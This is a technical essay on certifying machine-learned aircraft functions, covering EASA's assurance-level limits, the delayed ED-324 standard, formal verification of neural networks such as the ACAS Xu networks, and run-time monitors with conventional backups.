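EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Developers, authorities and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model produced a result, while a pilot needs something brief and relevant at the right moment. For example, a display might outline what the detector has identified as the runway, so that the pilot can see at a glance if it is actually a road. The pilot can use the outline without knowing anything about the model's weights, but it doesn't help when cloud hides the real runway.

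EASA accepts that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". An applicant that can't fully meet the objectives for assurance or explanation may have to deal with the remaining risk in another way, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. For instance, the applicant could add an independent monitor with a backup.

This provision is candid and sensible, but it leaves the authority with a difficult judgement. If a detector meets every objective except robustness in fog, its maker can restrict it to clear weather, and the reviewer can see that the restriction covers the shortfall. With a shortfall in generalisation, the detector may fail in conditions nobody can identify, so no restriction can exclude them. The mitigation then has to work whatever the cause of the error.

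### Limits by assurance level

In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept no learned items at assurance levels A or B, even if they follow the process. These levels correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. EASA's reasons are that operators have little experience with functions approved in this way and that some objectives at the highest levels have no means of compliance yet.

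This limit applies to supervised learning, in which the training examples are labelled with the right answers. The highest level for unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, is D. An example would be a program that groups engine vibration records and flags unusual ones. EASA considers its means of compliance even less mature for unsupervised learning, particularly for LM-04. It left reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, for a later issue.

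The taxiway sign warning that Pai analysed could therefore qualify, because a missing alert is only a minor failure condition. A runway detector that steered an airliner to touchdown in cloud could not qualify, because a wrong position could destroy the aircraft. The limit works only if the maker judges the severity of a failure correctly, and Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots that proved wrong.

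Another argument for stopping at level C, although EASA doesn't make it, is that this is about the most critical level at which anyone could hope to check a learned function's failure rate directly. A major failure condition may occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. Supporting that figure takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would accumulate in one year. Supporting the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous condition would take the same fleet a century.

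In conventional practice, a maker can sometimes meet a high assurance level with two independent items developed to a lower one, because both would have to be wrong at the same time to cause a failure. EASA forbids this reduction for items inside a learned component, so makers cannot use it to get around the limit. The ban makes sense when the items are two networks, because networks trained on similar photographs may well make the same mistake in snow.

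### Have later proposals kept the limits?

Since Issue 02, EASA has moved from guidance towards rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a draft rule for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft contains general specifications for trustworthy AI that could eventually apply across aviation.

This proposal still limits how critical an AI system can be. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA describes the framework as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and as barring continuous learning in safety-related ones. That description does not specify the limit, so it confirms that one exists but not that levels A and B remain closed.

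The draft rule has no direct effect on the certification of a particular airliner until a second rule connects it to the existing aviation rules. In November 2025, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal for this second rule would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) list of recent work for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities included only the first proposal, which suggests that the second was still to come. Connecting the rules is a large job, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list regulations on crew licensing, air traffic management, drones and aerodromes, along with all the related certification specifications.

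EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit statements of knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which operate with a person in a remote position or with nobody present. The broader scope does not in itself permit the use of these techniques in critical functions, and the inclusion of Level 3 is not a sign that EASA is about to approve pilotless airliners.

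*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports a proposal in the draft that could loosen the limits. EASA would lower a function's required assurance level by one step if the function demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, no level could drop below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. If a maker could apply the reduction before checking the function against the ceiling, a level B function would become level C and might qualify. It is unclear from the essay whether EASA intends this.

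A maker that asks for less assurance because its system offers a "net safety benefit" needs evidence of that benefit from somewhere else. Suppose runway accidents happen ten times in 100 million flights, and a learned warning would prevent six of them but cause one through false alarms. The warning would cut accidents from ten to five, and an authority that refused it because the evidence was incomplete would be responsible for the five extra accidents. But both the six and the one are estimates, and the assurance work is what makes them believable. Trial running in the background, with nobody acting on the output, could supply some of the missing evidence, and the essay reports that EASA allows for this.

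The idea is less of a break with history than the essay claims when it says that certification has only ever considered what happens when something fails. The FAA's 2016 policy on optional safety equipment already accepts lighter evidence for devices that no rule requires, for much the same reason.

### The delayed industry standard

EASA expects to take much of the detail from ED-324, a standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together (SAE's number for it is ARP6983). EUROCAE once aimed to publish it on 31 December 2025, but by August 2025 both organisations were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

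Anyone who registered could comment on the draft between August and mid-September 2025, through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee then had to deal with those comments, which may account for some of the delay.

The title of ED-324 has also changed, from a "process standard" for products implementing AI in the consultation draft to "development and assurance considerations" for equipment that uses machine learning. The new wording is narrower and more modest, although a title is weak evidence of what the text requires. EUROCAE (2026) still used the older title in its annual report and called ED-324 the first international standard of its kind.

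Because of the delay, applicants have EASA's objectives but no agreed way to satisfy them. A company can propose its own methods, as aviation rules generally allow, but it has to persuade the authority to accept each one. Publication won't solve this immediately, because three companion reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning aren't due until June 2027.

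### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan based on general principles, without numbered objectives like EASA's. The FAA wants to work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses and learn from them, and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and expects the two to need different kinds of assurance.

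The authorities agree on much, including caution about functions that learn in service and the need to introduce machine learning gradually. They differ more in how they describe the human role. EASA classifies systems by how they share work with people and writes about "human-AI teaming". The FAA's principles include avoiding personification because, in its view, treating a program like a colleague makes it less clear who is responsible for it. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but it could affect what evidence each authority accepts, because EASA's objectives for teaming (shared goals, ways of communicating) do not obviously fit a framework that treats the system as equipment.

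EASA gives manufacturers seeking both approvals early notice of what it may ask for, while the FAA leaves more to be settled within each project. This notice is useful only if the final rules resemble it. The delay to ED-324 also matters because a shared standard should bring the two regulators' approaches closer.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of an American project that evaluated current verification methods from September 2021 to September 2024. It describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

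### Trials of the guidance

EASA has tested its objectives on several functions with the companies developing them. It examined a system that uses camera images to guide a pilot to a runway with Daedalean, and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. Other examples include suggesting radio frequencies to pilots, predicting how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and finding damage in X-ray images of parts.

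These trials applied the guidelines only partially, to test whether the objectives are workable, and gave no one certification credit. A successful trial is evidence that developers can produce the documents EASA asks for. Only service experience can show whether a function with those documents fails less often than one without them, and a handful of trials won't provide much of that experience.

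In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA does not expect to approve systems that share authority with people before 2035, or fully autonomous ones before 2050. He advises training schools to concentrate for now on systems that assist people.

### Objections from pilots and engineers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, thinks EASA is already too permissive. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants learned functions certified to the same standards as everything else on board, and opposes giving them even limited authority to act. It also worries that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may give a made-up answer without alerting the crew.

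EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have, limits how critical they may be, and requires explanations and designs that let people understand their limitations and step in. It told the Asian and Pacific authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that it requires additional evidence.

The two sides hardly disagree if "the same standards" means the same level of safety. If it means the same methods, the pilots' position would exclude nearly every neural network, even harmless ones, because nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. That seems too strict for a battery monitor. The pilots' position is much more persuasive for a function that moves the controls near the ground, and EASA's limits currently exclude such functions.

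The pilots also have a good point about authority. A Level 2 system is allowed to act on its own because a person can override it, but overriding helps only if the person recognises the error in time and has the strength and information to correct it. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had switches that could stop MCAS. EASA concedes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for evidence on alerts, training and recovery. How well EASA tests that evidence will probably matter more than how it defines Level 2.

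Some engineers argue that much of the existing framework can stay. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that machine learning can do some jobs that conventional engineering can't readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility, but in other cases only does a known job more efficiently. Where that job already has a complete specification, as with the network that imitates a collision avoidance table, much of the W-shaped process is unnecessary. Dmitriev and colleagues went further, arguing that their airport sign classifier could meet existing standards at level C if they treated data sets as requirements and used two dissimilar networks.

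EASA agrees with a large part of this. It keeps conventional requirements for the system, the surrounding software and the final integration, and confines learning assurance to the layers in between. Its data requirements also resemble what Dmitriev and colleagues did. The sharper disagreement is over the two networks. EASA bans reducing assurance levels inside a learned component, so it would not accept the argument if each network were developed to a lower level than the function needs. To overturn the ban, engineers would need to show how often dissimilar networks fail on the same images. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 conventional programs gives little reason to expect that the networks fail independently.

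## What can be proved mathematically about a neural network?

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen region, including those that lie between tested inputs. An engineer states a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the first condition but breaks the second. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property for the whole region. If it finds one, the engineer learns which input violates the property. The verifier may also run out of time before it does either.

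### A network small enough to check by hand

In many networks, the step that replaces a negative total with zero is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). This network, adapted from an example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, work through, has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.

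The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so y can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because a and b are never both positive.

The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.8, the first case would give a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

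Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting. If x lies between 0.2 and 1, for example, the input to the second unit is always negative, so b is zero and there is nothing to split. Another method is to bound each unit by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

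y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, which proves the property without splitting into cases. Several current verifiers propagate lines like these through every layer and split into cases only where the resulting bound is too loose.

### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex study

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of airborne collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers calculated the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

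Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network scores every possible piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, because it can't rule out errors between the tested points. Their program, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, repairs the mismatch, and splits the problem into cases only if the same unit has needed five repairs. Splitting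 on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
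| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties, 42 networks each) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six further properties, each for a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total, or 2.7 hours each.

One counterexample revealed a real error. When the aircraft were well separated vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network could give advice that was neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict". The table gave different advice in that case, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

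The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was judged acceptable. If it is, the mistake was in the property rather than the networks. A verifier can't detect a mistaken property, so engineers have to validate formal properties as they do ordinary requirements.

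The properties also concern only single pieces of advice. They do not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because proving that would require adding a model of how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers attempt now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won both competitions.

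The ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller ones in the competition, with about 13,000 parameters each. The 2026 rules allowed an average of just under two minutes for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. VGGNet16, an image classifier, is at the other extreme, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The organisers set only 18 problems on it and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. Researchers are attempting to verify networks of this size, but that doesn't mean verifiers can prove everything an engineer might want to know about them. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

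An authority would also have to ask how far it can trust the verifier. The competition discourages guessing by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding only 10 for a right one, but not every entry produces proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extremes, and its developer acknowledges that its "property holds" answers are unsound. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant that two researchers directed over two months. A maker that wanted certification credit for vibecheck's proofs would need evidence beyond its score that the tool is correct. One solution, which Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017, is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

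### Safety nets: keeping the table where the network fails

A network could satisfy all ten Reluplex properties and still disagree with the ACAS Xu table in encounters that none of them covers. A safety net deals with every disagreement by keeping part of the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe an earlier design from 2021 that works as follows:

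1. Before flight, engineers divide the input space into boxes whose edges are values listed in the table.
2. For each box, a verifier tries to show that all the advice the network could give there is consistent with the table.
3. If the verifier can't show this, engineers store the table's entries for that box. The stored boxes are the safety net.
4. In flight, the computer first looks for the current input among the stored boxes. If it finds the input there, it uses the table's advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

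A box that the verifier can't settle goes into the safety net even if the network is right everywhere inside it. The verifier's limits therefore increase memory use but don't reduce safety. The 2021 study used 304,000 boxes, but it covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to loss of separation.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replaced the proofs with an exhaustive check. They used two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. For each, they ran the network at every point in the table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong.

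| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the network gets right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.) The researchers trained each network on the whole table, leaving no data for testing. The network only has to memorise a finite table, and the stored corrections make up for whatever it fails to memorise, so the lack of test data is not the serious fault it would normally be.

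They argue that this satisfies LM-04, EASA's objective on generalisation, because there are no unseen inputs for which performance could be worse. The argument is sound for the points in the table, but a real encounter will nearly always fall between them. The system then uses the nearest point. The horizontal table has adjacent entries at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 43,000 feet as if it were at 40,000. The table's directions are nine degrees apart. The original systems interpolate between points, and the proof for the 2021 design established agreement over whole boxes. With the 2026 design, engineers know what the advice will be in every encounter, but they need separate evidence that advice calculated for the nearest point is safe at the actual position.

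The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. But the 4 GiB table covers a much larger problem. For the two simplified systems, a plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, in each case less than the system's safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be halved, since nine kinds of advice fit into half a byte. The study shows that the method gives the right advice at every point, but not that the network saves memory at this scale.

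They acknowledge that their problem is much smaller than the one ACAS Xu addresses. Their horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. They estimate that covering the full range of conditions with a comparable spacing between points would require about 1.2 billion points per network.

### Why the method does not carry over to images

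A safety net needs a reference answer for every input and few enough inputs to cover them all. ACAS Xu meets both conditions, but an image detector meets neither. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 levels of grey, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with about 24,000 digits.

The lack of a reference answer is the more basic problem. "The intruder is less than 5,000 feet away" is a condition on one input. "A pedestrian is present" is also clear, but nobody can write it as a condition on pixel brightness, as with the runway detector.

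Proofs about image classifiers usually concern local robustness. The engineer picks an image x and a small number δ, and the verifier tries to show that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested the same property on an ACAS Xu network. For one input point, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs would alter the advice, and found a change of no more than 0.05 that did. Proofs can take much longer for a larger δ. For another input point, the proof took 6 seconds for a δ of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

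Such a proof is useful evidence that sensor noise below δ will not change the answer, and stronger evidence than a test on a few hundred noisy copies of the image. But it doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows that it will also miss that pedestrian in every slightly altered version. The proof also covers very little of what happens on a road. When a pedestrian takes one step sideways, some pixels change from coat to background, which is far more than a δ of 1% allows. Each proof covers only one photograph and its slightly altered versions, so even with ten thousand proofs, the developers would still need statistics to draw conclusions about a new photograph.

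One way to avoid this problem is to describe the scene with a few numbers. A set of problems in the 2026 competition joins a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead to a second network that examines those pictures. The combined network has only five inputs, one of which is the distance, so an engineer can write a property in terms of distance. The proof applies to the pictures that the first network can generate. Real photographs may differ from these in ways that matter, and the proof gives no information about how often they do.

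### From real numbers to an aircraft's computer

Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, whereas computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets the exact sum, 100.8, and rounds it to 101. A verifier could therefore prove that the sum is below 101, even though the computer may output 101.

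Rounding can also affect the verifier. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results. The competition's earlier rules created a related problem by allowing a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. In principle, the organisers could have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how a particular computer runs the network. PyRAT, one of the entrants, is designed to account for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

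The usual remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the best advice always scores at least 0.01 more than the next best. If the aircraft's computer never changes a score by more than 0.001, the gap can shrink by 0.002 at most and the advice stays the same. The engineers then have to show that the computer's changes stay within 0.001.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA apply this idea to ordinary acceptance tests. They define semantics preservation as the installed model still meeting every acceptance limit that the trained model met. If the largest permitted error is R and the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, the installed model meets the limit whenever the trained model's error is at most R − ε. They derive similar margins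 for other measures of accuracy, and the smallest margin applies to the whole comparison.

The more of the calculation the engineers specify, the more closely the two models should agree. A purely mathematical description leaves the most room for differences. Engineers can also specify the number format and what happens when a result is too large for it, then the order of every addition and multiplication, and then how the processor carries out each one. With all of this specified, the two models should agree to the last bit, but Valot and colleagues think achieving this would take a great deal of work because training software is complicated and changes often.

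They tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The tightest margin was 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the largest differences from the trained model were:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
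| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

With 32-bit numbers, the difference is about 10,000 times smaller than the margin, so rounding is unlikely to matter for this network. But Valot and colleagues measured the differences on samples and did not prove a limit for all inputs. If the samples were independent and typical of operation, 4,288 successes would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the difference exceeds the margin for fewer than about 0.07% of inputs. An engineer who combined this result with a formal proof would reach only a statistical conclusion. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the margin to future work.

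A safety net of the 2026 kind can avoid the problem because its table is finite, so engineers can repeat the whole check on the aircraft's computer. Without the repeat, the stored corrections could miss a point where the network was right on the workstation but rounding on the aircraft's computer made it wrong. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, running the vertical networks at all 36 million points would take about half an hour. A processor a hundred times slower would take about two days.

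## Can a conventional monitor make a machine-learned function acceptable?

Engineers can design an aircraft to survive many of a runway detector's mistakes, even though nobody can prove that the detector will find the runway in every image. In run-time assurance, a conventionally developed monitor checks the learned function during flight and switches to a simpler backup if it finds a problem. For the runway detector, the monitor could use satellite navigation to compare the reported runway position with the surveyed one. The backup could be an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away.

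### Simple programs that supervise complicated ones

Run-time assurance works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Sorting a long list quickly takes a complex program, but a much simpler one can check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct can sort the original list, so the user gets a correctly sorted list even if the complex program has errors.

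The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, summarises the design as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. Sha and three colleagues had named this design the Simplex architecture in 1998.

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any "complex function" that has not been through accepted design assurance, including neural networks and off-the-shelf car parts. Four conventionally assured components surround the function: an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, a recovery function that serves as the backup,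 and a switch that selects which output the aircraft uses.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), members of the working group that revised the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and backup need as much assurance as the function they protect would have needed on its own. If the learned function's job calls for level A, all the components around it must meet level A. The strictest work therefore applies to components that engineers can specify, rather than to a network that nobody can trace to requirements.

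Even a simple monitor can contain errors. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) examined Copilot, a tool that NASA uses to generate monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes a short description of what to check, and Copilot translates it into C code. The researchers built a program to prove that each translation behaves like the original description, and found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers then fixed. One bug gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, so a monitor could have treated level flight as a climb. The proofs cover only the translation, so engineers still have to validate that the monitor checks for the right thing.

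### Taking over in time

A monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore calculate how much room the backup needs. For a car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, this is:

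distance needed = v × t + v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 35 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 25 while braking. The wall is what ASTM calls a predefined bound, a limit that the system must never break. The monitor's trigger threshold must therefore be at least 35 metres before the wall.

On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor assumes a dry road and brakes 35 metres from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second, even though every component has met its requirements. A conventional monitor can therefore be only partly specified too, but an engineer can see the assumption about the road in the formula and correct it.

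The backup must also work safely from every state in which it may take over. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a check called coverage. For each point in the learned function's intended range of operation, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation at that point.

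This check can expose weaknesses in an obvious backup. A go-around is safe from most points on an approach, but not if the aeroplane lacks the fuel to try again or reach another airport. The aeroplane also has to land eventually, so the go-around is a complete backup only if the crew has another way to land. Similarly, stopping a car is not a safe backup if it stops on a railway crossing.

A provably safe backup controller can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a system that avoids the need for one by storing a sequence of commands it has already checked for safety. If the system can't check a new sequence in time, it follows the stored one. The backup controller can then be as untrustworthy as the main one, but engineers must trust the program that checks the commands and its model of how the vehicle moves.

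Switching can also cause problems. If the monitor returns control to the learned function as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold, the function may immediately push it out again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this repeated switching, or "chatter", can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. One remedy is hysteresis, setting the threshold for returning control further inside the safe region than the threshold for taking it. Another is to latch the backup, so that it stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person deciding that the problem is over.

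### When the monitor and the function fail together

Suppose the runway detector makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, the chance of an undetected error is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per approach

Now suppose that one detector error in ten has a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the others:

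10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁴ per approach

The shared cause makes an undetected error about a hundred times as likely. Improving the monitor's performance on the other 90% of errors would hardly help, because the shared errors alone contribute 10⁻⁴.

Testing the detector and the monitor separately cannot reveal this overlap. Testers would have to observe how the monitor responds to the detector's real errors. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these errors, they would need to see it catch about 3,000 without a miss. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that takes about three million approaches, as many as they would need to test the combined failure rate of 10⁻⁶ directly. Multiplying the two failure rates therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other grounds for believing that the failures are independent.

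The best grounds for expecting a monitor and a detector not to fail together are differences in how they work. Low sun that blinds the detector's camera would probably blind a second camera too, but it would not affect satellite navigation. Experience with digital controls in nuclear plants supports this. *GURU* (2026) cites a review that found that software faults common to identical copies were the main shared-cause concern and that diverse designs were the established defence. Diversity reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed. A monitor and a detector can also share a power supply, a clock or a mistaken definition of an acceptable approach.

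Even 10⁻⁶ would be too high if an undetected error could destroy the aircraft. With one approach per one-hour flight, it is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since autumn 2014. It uses the same design as a monitor for a neural network, except that it supervises a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and carries out the manoeuvre if the path would pass too close to the ground.

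In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That event shows that the system can save an aircraft in the situation its designers had in mind. It doesn't establish a success rate, which would require counting the times the system should have acted and didn't. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust. If that means one necessary recovery in fifty fails, the system is very useful as a last defence but far less reliable than a safety case would require of a function that prevents catastrophes.

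The designers worked hard to avoid unnecessary activations. They ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and recovered when they felt they had to. From the results, designers decided that an activation counts as nuisance-free if the aircraft is less than 1.5 seconds from the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds was roughly 1,350 feet of height. Pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which gives them less protection.

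Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. These exclusions are reasonable for a system that gives a trained pilot extra protection, but they would leave gaps in a monitor that had to make an unproved landing function acceptable, because that monitor would have to work during landing.

### A learned controller with a pilot as the backup

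Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a partly learned controller. A neural network learned the differences between the aircraft's real behaviour and the mathematical model engineers used to design the controller. A human safety pilot watched for bad behaviour and could take over. An appendix to the ASTM standard includes an example of this kind for an unmanned aircraft.

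The arrangement let engineers fly a controller they could not fully verify, and ASTM allows a person to serve as the backup. But it is weak evidence that a conventional monitor would work, because the safety pilot did the hardest part of the job, which was recognising misbehaviour. An experienced test pilot who expects trouble can recognise many kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has written down.

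The same working group also designed a light-aircraft autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A conventional monitor and backup act first, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot if they fail. In a third example, a German feasibility study for a cargo aircraft, the monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft crosses it, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

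### Monitors that check a physical limit

A geofence is easy to specify because the monitor needs only the aircraft's position, its speed and a map. Limits on height, bank angle or control-surface movement are also easy to specify. An engineer can write the limit as a formula and test the monitor against it without knowing how the learned function reaches its decisions.

Obstacle detection is harder, but part of it can be specified in the same way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a monitor for self-driving cars that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its detection program is conventional, and researchers have worked out when it is certain to detect an obstacle. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if:

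y ≥ kx + b

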